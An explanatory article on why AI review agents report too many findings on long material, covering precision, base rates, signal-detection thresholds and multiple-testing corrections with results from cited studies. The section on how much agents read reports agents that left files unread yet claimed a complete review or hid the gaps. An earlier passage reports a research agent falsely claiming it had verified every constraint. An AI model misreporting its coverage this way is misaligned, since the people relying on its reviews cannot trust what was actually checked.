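# Why AI agents that review long documents report too many findings

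## What a review agent does and how its findings are scored

A review agent, or reviewer, is a language model that looks for faults in something already written, such as a change to a program, a contract, a scientific paper, or the log of another AI agent's work. Most reviewers also have tools, so they can open files, search, and run commands. The reviewer returns a list of findings. Each finding describes one suspected fault, usually with its location and an explanation.

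People who receive these lists often find them too long. CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer that comments on proposed code changes, had more than 200,000 installations on GitHub by March 2026. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to, and found that developers had rejected 56.3% of them. Those comments were less than a tenth of the 332,693 collected, and developers may be more likely to reply to comments they disagree with, so the rejection rate across all comments could be lower. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% of developers reported too many AI comments and 16% reported duplicates. This problem is called over-generation, which means reporting more findings than the material warrants, whether the extra ones are false, trivial or repeated.

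Some reviewers report too few problems. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 ninety code patches, 35 correct and 55 subtly wrong. At high effort, it rejected only 2 of the correct patches but accepted 25 of the wrong ones.

### One review from start to finish

A review agent rarely reads everything it is asked to review. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), coding agents audited 20 whole software repositories. Agents that got a repository in one piece reported a handful of findings and caught under 1% of the bugs that the maintainers later fixed. So the researchers split each repository's files into 5 to 90 groups and ran a separate session on each group. The agent in each session received its group's files in full, a description of the project, and short snippets of the code that calls those files or is called by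 them. It had to fetch anything else itself.

Excess findings can arise even at this stage, because the reviewer may not have seen the information that shows a suspicious passage is correct. CodeRabbit once flagged a critical fault in code that loads results page by page, warning that the loop might never stop. The developer answered that the loop does stop, because the server decides whether there is a next page. In *Level Up!*, 32% of developers traced incorrect AI feedback to unwritten project knowledge, and 28% to code or documents outside the change under review.

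Next, the reviewer picks out possible faults, some of which may be ordinary work. This mistake is easy to make with a trajectory, the step-by-step record of what an agent thought, did and saw, because trajectories contain many failed commands. *ROSS* (2026) points out that a failed command may reveal a bad action, a missing prerequisite, or just the negative result of a sensible probe. A reviewer that treats every error message as an error by the agent will produce a long list of findings.

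Then the reviewer should test its suspicions and drop the ones that fail. Many reviewers can run code to do this, but running code doesn't always test the suspicion. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had a coding agent review 300 short programs. The agent ran commands in 171 of the reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. Such a run can show that the correction works, but not that the original was broken. Yet the agent rejected the program in all 171 reviews.

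The agent then writes up the remaining findings. Paina and colleagues required a description, a location, a code snippet, a severity, a suggested fix and a confidence score for each bug. At this step, the agent can report a remark about style as a defect or list one fault twice. Shen and colleagues tried to prevent the first error by instructing the reviewer to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to file everything else as feedback. When several sessions cover the same material, someone also has to merge their lists, and the reader sees any duplicates the merge misses.

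A finding about a trajectory has the same parts as one about code. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) includes an annotated error from a research agent's final report. The agent gives the right answer but repeats its claim that it independently verified every constraint, which the record does not support. The location is the final report, and the fault is the unsupported claim, which a reviewer would miss by checking only the answer.

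Researchers score a review by comparing its findings with a list of known faults. A finding and a listed fault may describe the same problem in different words, so a second model usually does the matching. In *PROBE*, a finding matches a listed bug if fixing the root cause of either one would also fix the other. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) uses a looser rule for security holes, which counts a known vulnerability as found if acting on the findings would have substantially mitigated it. The same list of findings can score differently under the two rules.

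### Four kinds of unwanted finding

A false finding reports a fault that doesn't exist. A trivial finding is true, but the reader has no use for it. A duplicate finding reports a fault that has already been reported or fixed. An unverifiable finding reports a fault that nobody can confirm or rule out with reasonable effort. Only false findings are false positives in the strict sense.

Of the 17,500 CodeRabbit comments that developers rejected, Lin and colleagues classed 43.3% as false and 4.7% as redundant. The remaining 52% concerned deliberate compromises by the developer, matters of taste, or issues outside the scope of the change. "Trivial" fits these only loosely. In one case, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling to a function, which is reasonable advice in general, but the developer replied that the code was a prototype. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) likewise found that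 intentional design decisions were the most common reason for not adopting an agent's comment, and core developers accounted for 72% of those cases. The value of a true finding can therefore depend on plans that only the project's insiders know.

The CodeRabbit figures have no category for findings that nobody could verify, because the labeller (GPT-5.1 for most of the comments) had to choose one of five reasons. *PROBE* gives some idea of how common these findings are. In that study, a panel of models tried to demonstrate each reported bug on a real input, and could return "inconclusive". The researchers also graded 180 of the findings by hand. The panel, the human grader or both could not decide on 49 of them.

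### Long material and long runs

In this field, "length" can mean the size of the material under review or how long the reviewer works, including how much it reads, how many commands it issues and how much it reasons. The two are easy to confuse when the material is a trajectory, because both are then measured in steps, tool calls and tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe a trajectory as containing the agent's instructions and settings, the loop of actions and responses, and the final submission with its grading. The loop alone can run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

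A review agent does not necessarily read more when the material is longer. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, worked with five collections of failed trajectories, with median lengths from 2,400 to 286,000 tokens. In one collection, TRAIL, the median log was 100,000 tokens. The reviewer used tools to fetch pieces of the log, and had read about 20,000 tokens of distinct text after its first attempt and 24,000 after its fourth.

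Shen and colleagues instead kept the material fixed and had the models work longer. Opus's median output rose from about 1,100 tokens at low effort to about 2,950 at high effort. It accepted 37 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort and 25 at high effort, and it rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones at every setting. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2, 7 and 4 correct patches at low, medium and high effort. A sample of 35 correct patches is too small to settle much, but neither model's false alarms rose steadily with effort.

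The result looks different in a whole repository, where there is more to find. When Paina and colleagues raised the effort of the model GPT-5.6 Luna from its lowest setting to the highest they tried, its findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636. The share that matched a bug the maintainers later fixed barely changed (6.5% and 7.1%). By this measure the average finding was no worse, but someone reading the whole list would have to go through about 6,200 unmatched findings instead of 1,900.

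### Precision, recall and F-scores

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real faults. Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reported. Suppose a contract has 200 clauses, 10 of them faulty, and three reviewers mark the clauses they consider faulty.

| Reviewer | Clauses flagged | Faulty clauses among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | Correct clauses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
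| Eager | 27 | 8 | 30% | 80% | 0.43 | 0.60 | 19 of 190 (10%) |
| Cautious | 8 | 5 | 63% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.52 | 3 of 190 (1.6%) |
| Flags everything | 200 | 10 | 5% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 190 of 190 (100%) |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, that is $2PR/(P+R)$. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so perfect recall does little for the reviewer that flags everything. F-beta is the general form:

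$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more weight, and a $\beta$ below 1 gives precision more weight. This choice can decide which reviewer ranks higher. With the same flags, the cautious reviewer scores higher on F1 and the eager one scores higher on F2. Choosing $\beta$ therefore means judging how bad a missed fault is compared with a wasted check, and reporting only F1 makes that judgement by default.

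The table assumes that the list of ten faults is complete, which is seldom safe. In *PROBE*, no model's precision reached 9% when findings were scored against the maintainers' fixes, yet evaluators judged 85% of the findings valid. The table also counts clauses, whereas Shen and colleagues counted whole patches, each with a single verdict, and a rejected patch can contain one finding or several. Rates per clause, per finding and per document measure different things, even when they have the same name.

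### The two meanings of "false-positive rate"

The eager reviewer flagged 19 correct clauses, which is 10% of the 190 correct clauses and 70% of its 27 flags. The literature uses "false-positive rate" for both percentages.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses "false-positive rate" in the first sense, for the share of correct programs that a model wrongly fails. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) appears to use it in the second sense when it describes unacceptable false-positive rates in AI-written bug reports. Its example is the software project curl, which closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. That figure does not measure how often a model flags sound code.

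Farrag's results contain both quantities for the same reviewers. Asked to explain and fix what they rejected, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs, after corrections to the benchmark's faulty labels. If 10 of every 100 incoming programs are buggy, 34.7% of the rejections are then wrong. If 30 are buggy, 12.1% are. The reviewers behave identically in the two cases, and only the supply of real bugs differs. With $\pi$ for the share of items that are faulty, $H$ for the share of faulty items flagged and $FA$ for the share of correct items flagged, the link is:

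$$P = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)\,FA}$$

It is safer to keep "false-alarm rate" for $FA$, with its unit, and to express the other quantity through precision.

### Sensitivity and the reporting threshold

When one reviewer flags 27 clauses and another flags 8, the first may be worse at telling faulty clauses from correct ones. Or the two may be equally good at this, but the first needs less evidence to flag a clause. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates these two explanations.

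A reviewer can be modelled as giving every clause a score for how suspicious it looks. Faulty clauses score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and the reporting threshold is the score above which the reviewer flags a clause. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also flags more correct clauses. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a reviewer that was told to look again for missed bugs and found more of them, along with more noise.

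*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard estimates, where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

Here $d'$ is sensitivity and $c$ is the threshold, where a higher $c$ means more reluctance to report. For the contract, the eager and cautious reviewers have nearly the same $d'$, 2.12 and 2.15, but their thresholds are 0.22 and 1.07. So the whole gap between 30% and 63% precision can come from readiness to report, and using a more capable model would be the wrong way to fix it.

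The reviewer that flags everything flags faulty and correct clauses at the same rate, and so does one that flags clauses by coin toss. Neither distinguishes the two groups, so both have zero sensitivity in the signal-detection sense. "Sensitivity" is also a common synonym for recall, and in that sense the reviewer that flags everything has perfect sensitivity.

A model's threshold for rejecting work can shift without a loss of ability. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on checking restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's criteria. The researchers varied how detailed an account of prior checking came with each recommendation, and whether each customer review in the evidence named the restaurant it described. With no names and no account of checking, the models wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations. With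 a detailed account and still no names, they rejected 60%, while the share of bad recommendations they caught stayed at 99% to 100%. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 without a loss of ability as measured by $d'$ (2.42 and 2.66), though catch rates that close to 100% make $d'$ a rough estimate. There were only 19 tasks, and the effect was concentrated in three of the five models, but it is clear enough that the extra rejections fell on correct recommendations.

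*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a rule for how much evidence people who check AI-assisted work need before they flag an item, and the arithmetic is the same for a model. The evidence needed rises with the ratio of correct items to faulty ones, and with how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. The contract has 19 correct clauses for each faulty one. If both errors are equally bad, and both kinds of correct decision are equally good, a clause belongs on the list only when what the reviewer sees is at least 19 times as likely in a faulty clause as in a correct one. If catching a fault matters 19 times as much as sparing a correct clause, slightly more likely is enough, although such a clause is still almost 19 times as likely to be correct as faulty.

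Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a low threshold makes sense when searching agent logs for the rare occasion on which an agent deleted a database. A person can quickly check each candidate, so a few false alarms are a small burden compared with the harm a miss could do. A low threshold suits a reviewer that comments on every code change a team makes less well, because somebody has to read all of its false alarms every day.

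## How false findings add up as a document gets longer

A reviewer that wrongly flags only 1% of correct passages will still produce many false findings if it checks enough of them. Whether these outnumber the real findings depends on how many real faults the document contains.

Take a document of $N$ passages, $D$ of which contain a real fault. A passage could be a clause, a function or one step of a trajectory, as long as the reviewer judges each one once and reports at most one finding on it. The reviewer flags a share $s$ of the faulty passages (its detection rate) and a share $f$ of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate per passage). For now, assume that neither rate changes with length. On average the reviewer then reports $Ds$ true findings and $(N-D)f$ false ones, which gives a precision of

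$$P \approx \frac{Ds}{Ds + (N-D)f}$$

This is the earlier formula for precision, with $D/N$ as the share of faulty items. It is approximate because it divides one average by another, and the precision of a single review can differ substantially from it. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false finding in a document with no faults is $1-(1-f)^N$.

With $D = 4$, $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.01$, length has this effect:

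| Passages | Expected true findings | Expected false findings | Precision | Chance of a false finding if the document has no faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 95% | 18% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 1.96 | 62% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 19.96 | 14% | nearly 100% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in all three rows. Rewriting the formula as odds, true findings against false ones, makes it easier to see what changed:

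$$\frac{P}{1-P} \approx \frac{D}{N-D} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

The first factor depends on the document and the second on the reviewer. Making the document ten times longer without adding faults divides the odds that a finding is real by about ten. Better detection can't make up for that. At 2,000 passages, catching every fault would raise precision only from 14% to 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 24%.

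To reach 90% precision at that length with the same detection rate, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.018%, or one false alarm in 5,600 correct passages. Confirming a rate that low requires testing on many correct passages. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which tests models that judge the trajectories of customer-support agents, reports no false alarms in 100 clean runs. That result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6% per run. At that rate, if 5% of runs are faulty, precision would be only 55%.

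At a given error rate, the average number of false findings depends on the total number of passages reviewed, however they are divided into documents. A reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of faultless passages will produce an average of 20 false findings in 2,000 of them, whether they come from one document or a hundred. Splitting a long document into parts therefore helps only if the reviewer judges passages more accurately in shorter texts.

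### When real faults grow with length

Precision fell in the table because $D$ stayed at 4 while $N$ grew. If 2% of passages were faulty at every length, the three documents would contain 0.4, 4 and 40 faults on average, and precision would be 62% for all of them. Someone would still have to read about 20 false findings in the longest document, but it would also have 32 true ones. With 12 faults in 2,000 passages, precision would be 33%. Greater length therefore lowers precision only when the faults that count become rarer per page.

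Code review offers some evidence that longer material can contain more real faults. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer the company runs on nearly all its own code changes. The reviewer averaged 0.5 findings on changes of under 50 lines and 7.5 on changes of over 1,000 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. If most of the extra findings on large changes had been false, that share should have been much higher.

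However, these figures come from the company itself, which doesn't break down the 1% by size of change, and engineers may not mark every wrong finding. The system also tries to filter out false positives before reporting, so its false-alarm rate may be very low at every length.

$D$ also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that longer runs contain more minor errors, but that a failed run has only one critical error, the one that decided the failure, however long it is. $D$ is therefore always 1 for a reviewer that has to find the critical error, but grows with the length of the run for a reviewer that has to find every error.

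### Rare faults in logs and bibliographies

The first factor, $D/(N-D)$, captures the base-rate effect. When faults are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false findings than true ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in searching computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a small site writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each visible in about ten records, so only about one record in 50,000 is worth an alarm.

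Suppose the detector catches all of those records and also flags one harmless record in 100,000. Two thirds of its alarms are then real. If it catches only 70% of those records, 58% of its alarms are real. But if it catches them all and flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Although the two rates have equal weight in the formula, the false-alarm rate $f$ matters more in practice, because useful detection rates differ by a factor of about two, while false-alarm rates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

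Axelsson's figures were assumptions about a hypothetical site. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data and he doubted that intrusions would increase at the same rate. This is the case where $N$ grows and $D$ barely changes.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how often AI models flag bad references and how often they flag genuine ones when checking a bibliography. It then calculated each model's precision, the share of flagged references that are bad, for different shares of bad references. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 91% of the bad references and 15% of the genuine ones. Its precision would be 72% if 30% of references were bad, 11% if 2% were, and 3% if 0.5% were. In a paper with 50 references, one of them bad, it would usually catch the bad one but also raise seven or eight false alarms on average.

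The ratio $s/f$ decides which checker is more precise, and neither rate is enough alone. If 2% of references are bad, the figures are:

| Checker | Bad references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Precision at 2% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |

The third checker is a plain program that tests whether a reference's DOI, its permanent identifier, leads anywhere. It raises the fewest false alarms but ranks third because it catches so few bad references. The ranking would be the same for any share of bad references, since changing that share multiplies every checker's odds by the same factor.

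Kim and colleagues treat 2% as a realistic share for a conference, but their evidence is thin. They cite an audit by GPTZero, a company that makes AI-text detectors, which found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. That is about 1% of papers, and the share of references must be smaller. But the benchmark also counts real works cited with the wrong details, which may be more common than fabricated ones. If the true share is below 2%, all four precision figures are too high.

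### The link to multiple testing

The multiple-testing problem in statistics is closely related. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. A researcher who runs 100 tests where there is no real effect, and counts every p-value of 0.05 or less as a discovery, should expect five false discoveries. The cutoff corresponds to $f$ and the number of tests to $N$.

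The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$, so the researcher accepts only results with $p \le \alpha/m$. The chance of at least one false discovery is then at most $\alpha$, because each of the $m$ tests has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of producing one. For 2,000 tests and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the cutoff is 0.000025.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a milder standard. They limit the expected share of false discoveries among all reported discoveries, which for a reviewer would be roughly one minus precision. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

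$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the $k$ smallest. For independent tests, this keeps the expected false share at or below $q$.

Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons. Nine of the p-values fall below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction keeps three of them, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with $q = 0.05$ keeps four. The fourth is the comparison of death rates. Its p-value of 0.0095 is above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff for the fourth-smallest p-value, $\frac{4}{15} \times 0.05 = 0.013$.

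Corrections like these make tests miss more real effects. In simulations with 4 to 64 tests, Benjamini and Hochberg found that every method they compared detected a smaller share of the real effects as the number of tests grew. Similarly, a reviewer that demands more evidence in longer documents reports fewer false findings but misses more real faults. Under the bell-curve model of sensitivity and threshold, the reviewer in the first table has a $d'$ of 3.17. It could hold its precision at 90% by raising its threshold, but the share of faults it detects would fall from 80% to 56% in 200 passages and to 24% in 2,000.

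### Why the corrections do not transfer directly

Both corrections need valid p-values, and a reviewer doesn't supply any. A p-value is valid if correct passages get a value of 0.01 or lower at most 1% of the time, and the same holds for every other cutoff. A model's statement that it is 99% confident doesn't guarantee this.

A watermark is a statistical signal hidden in AI-written text, and its detector can calculate how text without the signal behaves. *TextSeal* (2026) can therefore search many stretches of a document, apply the Bonferroni correction, and cap the chance of falsely accusing a human author, whatever the document's length. Nobody has a comparable description of how a correct contract clause looks to a reviewer, so the same correction isn't available for contract review. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also assumes a list of hypotheses fixed in advance, but a reviewer forms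 its suspicions as it reads, and its report doesn't show how many passages it considered and dismissed.

A reviewer's errors are also not independent. In the main test by Kim and colleagues, which used mostly papers from 2021 to 2023, GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of genuine references. It flagged 76% of genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025. Many of these newer papers appeared after its training data ended, so one gap in its knowledge can produce false alarms throughout a bibliography. Mohammadi found similar clustering in a model that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The model wrongly flagged 33 of 100 clean runs, and all 33 came from three kinds of case that made up half of those runs.

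Clustering doesn't change the expected number of false findings, but it changes how they are distributed across documents. Suppose that 200 correct passages form 20 groups of ten, and that the reviewer has a 1% chance of misreading each group, either as a whole or not at all. It still makes two false findings per document on average. But the chance of at least one false finding is 18%, compared with 87% if errors were independent, and a document with any false findings has at least ten. Bonferroni's guarantee holds under this kind of dependence, so of the two obstacles, only the lack of valid p-values applies to that correction. The basic Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence.

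A reviewer can build valid p-values from passages known to be correct. It gives each of $n$ such passages a suspicion score, and the p-value of a new passage depends on how many of them score at least as high. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that these p-values depend on one another, but in a way that keeps the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure valid.

These p-values can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of correct passages used for comparison. For 2,000 passages and an $\alpha$ of 5%, Bonferroni would need about 40,000 correct passages before any finding could pass. The new document also has to resemble the correct material. Statisticians can reweight the examples when it doesn't, but *Almost Controlled* (2026) shows that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then loses its guarantee in finite samples. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language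 Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) applies such p-values to language model output, but it uses them to combine several scores for one answer rather than to judge many passages.

A reviewer that can run new experiments can more easily rule out false findings. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied AI systems that look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as how often it draws orange cats when someone asks for a cat in a kitchen. Without correction, 40% to 95% of the patterns the systems reported were false. The researchers then set aside half the queries to test each proposed pattern on fresh outputs, which gave valid p-values.

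They converted these into e-values, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, because a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values remains valid however the e-values depend on one another. The share of false discoveries fell to around the 10% target, and the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. A contract reviewer can't draw fresh outputs in this way, because the contract is one fixed text and asking again about the same clause may repeat the misreading that caused the flag.

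### Rates that change with length

These calculations treat $s$ and $f$ as fixed, but both may change as the material gets longer. The agents in *PROBE* that got a whole repository in one piece reported only a handful of findings, when a fixed false-alarm rate should have produced a very long list. An agent that fetches pieces of a long log may never judge most of the passages.

Precision could therefore fall faster or more slowly than in the first table. If the detection rate halved at 2,000 passages, precision would be 7% instead of 14%. If the false-alarm rate fell to a tenth of its value, precision would be 62%, the same as for 200 passages. If both rates fell by the same factor, precision would stay at 14%, but the reviewer would report fewer findings and miss more faults.

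## What happens to accuracy when there is more to read

Reviewers make more mistakes on longer material. In studies that count missed faults and false findings separately, recall usually falls more than precision. Whether false findings also become more common depends largely on how the reviewer treats the parts it hasn't read.

### Longer agent logs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 trajectories from agents that answered questions, searched the web, called software tools or handled customer requests. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the models had to do the same. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which a model agreed with the experts. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which a model picked the same first incorrect step as the experts, or agreed that there was none.

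Step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points on the longest quarter of trajectories from each source, depending on the model, and first-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. The paper doesn't say whether the baseline is the shorter three quarters or the full set. The judges in *Traverse*, a study of models that assess agent runs, also do worse on longer runs.

First-error accuracy would fall with length even if a model judged every step equally well, because finding the first error requires judging all the earlier steps correctly. Suppose a model wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, independently of one another. It has a 76% chance of reaching a first error at step 10 without a false alarm, but only a 56% chance if the error is at step 20. Step accuracy doesn't fall just because there are more steps, so its smaller drop is a better measure of how much harder each judgement became.

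Neither measure separates false findings from misses. Fan and colleagues analyzed the labels from two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B, and found that both labeled steps correct too often. Fan and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, in which a model marks a correct step as wrong because it reads a rule too strictly or applies a constraint that doesn't exist. For instance, a reviewer might fault a customer-service agent for looking up an order before confirming the customer's address, although no policy requires that sequence. The paper calls these cases false negatives because its positive label is "correct", but in a list of findings they are false positives. The paper lists them among the most prevalent errors but doesn't count them or link them to length.

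One such mistake can lead to others, because the instructions tell the model that any later step that depends on a wrong step is also wrong, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something independent. A reviewer that incorrectly marks step 3 as wrong may therefore mark many of the later steps as wrong too, and a longer trajectory has more of them.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* reports precision and recall separately. Its benchmark, TELBench, contains 1,000 research trajectories cut into spans, which are stretches of work with one local goal, such as a search or a source check. The researchers classed 600 trajectories as easy and 400 as hard. The hard ones tend to be longer, with subtler or sparser errors and more harmless exploration. These are the results for models that received the whole trajectory in one prompt:

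| Model | Precision, easy → hard | Recall, easy → hard | First-error accuracy, easy → hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% → 53% | 34% → 23% | 22% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% → 45% | 33% → 23% | 21% → 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34% → 39% | 23% → 11% | 16% → 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% → 39% | 22% → 13% | 16% → 5% |

Recall fell and precision rose for all four models. GPT-5.4 lost about a third of its recall. By the odds formula for precision, its precision could still rise only if it flagged about half as many of the correct spans, or if error spans were about twice as common relative to correct ones. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over trajectories. If errors were sparser in the hard cases, the model must have become less likely to flag any span. But every trajectory in the benchmark contains at least one error, so we can't tell from the results how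 often a model would flag a long trajectory with no errors.

The same study suggests that length is most likely to lower precision when it comes from searching. Across its wider collection of 2,790 trajectories, searching took up more spans than any other activity, but only 2.9% of search spans contained an error, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent made a decision. Extra searching therefore adds many correct passages but few errors, so at a fixed false-alarm rate, false findings increase much more than real ones.

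### How much agents actually read

A model that receives a whole log in its prompt at least has all the evidence, but an agent with tools chooses what to open and often stops before it has seen everything.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 files of mathematical proofs. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

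The eight commercial models had room for all the files. The largest job would have filled 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). However, the researchers chose demanding jobs because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so 67.9% isn't an estimate for reviews in general.

Each job also contained one to four injected faults. Agents reported a fault 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the faults, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Readers can't tell from the report which kind of run produced it, and may assume the agent checked any file the report doesn't mention and found nothing wrong.

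In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either forbade the use of sub-agents (further model sessions that take on part of a job) or required it. Requiring sub-agents raised the average share of lines read from 67% to 87%, and the share of injected faults reported from 50% to 70%. But when a review was incomplete, the model hid the gap or claimed full coverage 94% of the time with sub-agents and 81% without.

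Some agents missed faults that they had read. When a model received only the defective proof file and had to sign it off, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written steps.

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, tested agents on much larger collections, from 4,676 to 290,956 short or medium-length documents. The agent had to return every document that met a condition. Several of the ten tasks are close to reviewing, such as finding claims that the attached evidence refutes, programs that fail, or clinical notes that contain a medical error. About 5% of the documents in each collection were correct answers. On random halves of the collections, the agents scored as follows:

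| Agent | Tokens processed, relative to the collection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.06 times | 65% | 63% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.08 times | 65% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with Haiku 5.5 sub-agents | 2.56 times | 61% | 82% |
| GPT-6-Luna, made to read every document | 1.61 times | 44% | 81% |

The top two agents used so few tokens because they replaced most of the reading with rules. In the largest task, the agent had to find every statement that contradicts the passage attached to it. GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 of the 290,956 statement-passage pairs and wrote a program that looked for telltale negations, numbers, dates and actions. It ran the program on the whole collection, checked samples of the matches, and adjusted the rules over several rounds. It then returned 3,260 pairs, of which 2,057 were correct and about 1,200 were false. The correct ones made up 17.7% of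 the contradictions in the collection. Almost 99% of the pairs had never appeared in the model's context.

Rules like these fail when a simple test can't detect the fault. In the programming task, GPT-6.1-Sol ran the submitted programs on the sample inputs that came with each problem. But 221 of the 305 faulty programs passed those samples and failed only on hidden tests, and the agent missed 197 of the 221. In a fact-checking task, GPT-6-Astra filtered claims by how many words they shared with the evidence. The filter let through a claim that swapped two reviewers' ratings, because both numbers appeared in the evidence.

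In 184 of 200 runs on half-size collections, the final message from the agents that relied on rules didn't mention that the search had been incomplete. Opus 5.5, which read far more, gave a warning in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete.

### When partial reading causes false findings

Suppose a reviewer reads a random share $r$ of the passages and reports nothing about the rest. On average, it makes $rDs$ true findings and $r(N-D)f$ false ones. Precision stays the same because $r$ cancels out of its formula, but recall drops from $s$ to $rs$. So skipping passages causes misses but no extra false findings, as long as the reviewer reports nothing about what it skipped and each passage can be judged by itself.

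A reviewer reports false findings when it gives verdicts on text it hasn't read. Of the 2,057 correct pairs that GPT-6.1-Sol returned, 1,523 had never appeared in its context. Rules had picked them out. The same rules also picked out wrong pairs, which the model had no chance to reject because it never saw them.

False findings also appear when the reviewer reads a suspicious passage but not the one that clears it. CodeRabbit's false warning about an endless loop was one example. Missing evidence can also make the reviewer overlook a real finding, depending on how it treats doubtful cases. Zhang and colleagues saw Opus 5.5 make both errors. When it searched medical papers for a particular drug reaction, it sent its sub-agents only excerpts, asked how likely each paper was to qualify, and kept those above a cutoff. It missed 232 papers, of which 196 had passed its keyword screen but scored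 below the cutoff. In the contradiction task, its sub-agents marked 5,161 pairs as "uncertain". Opus looked at 30 of them and included them all.

Reading almost everything in the contradiction task produced a much longer list of findings, and a larger share of them were false. Opus reached 79.7% recall at 54.9% precision, or roughly 9,200 correct pairs and 7,600 false ones. That is four and a half times as many correct pairs and six times as many false ones as GPT-6.1-Sol found with its rules. The two agents used different models, so reading may not explain the whole difference. GPT-6-Luna, the cheapest model, had to read every document and had the lowest precision of the four.

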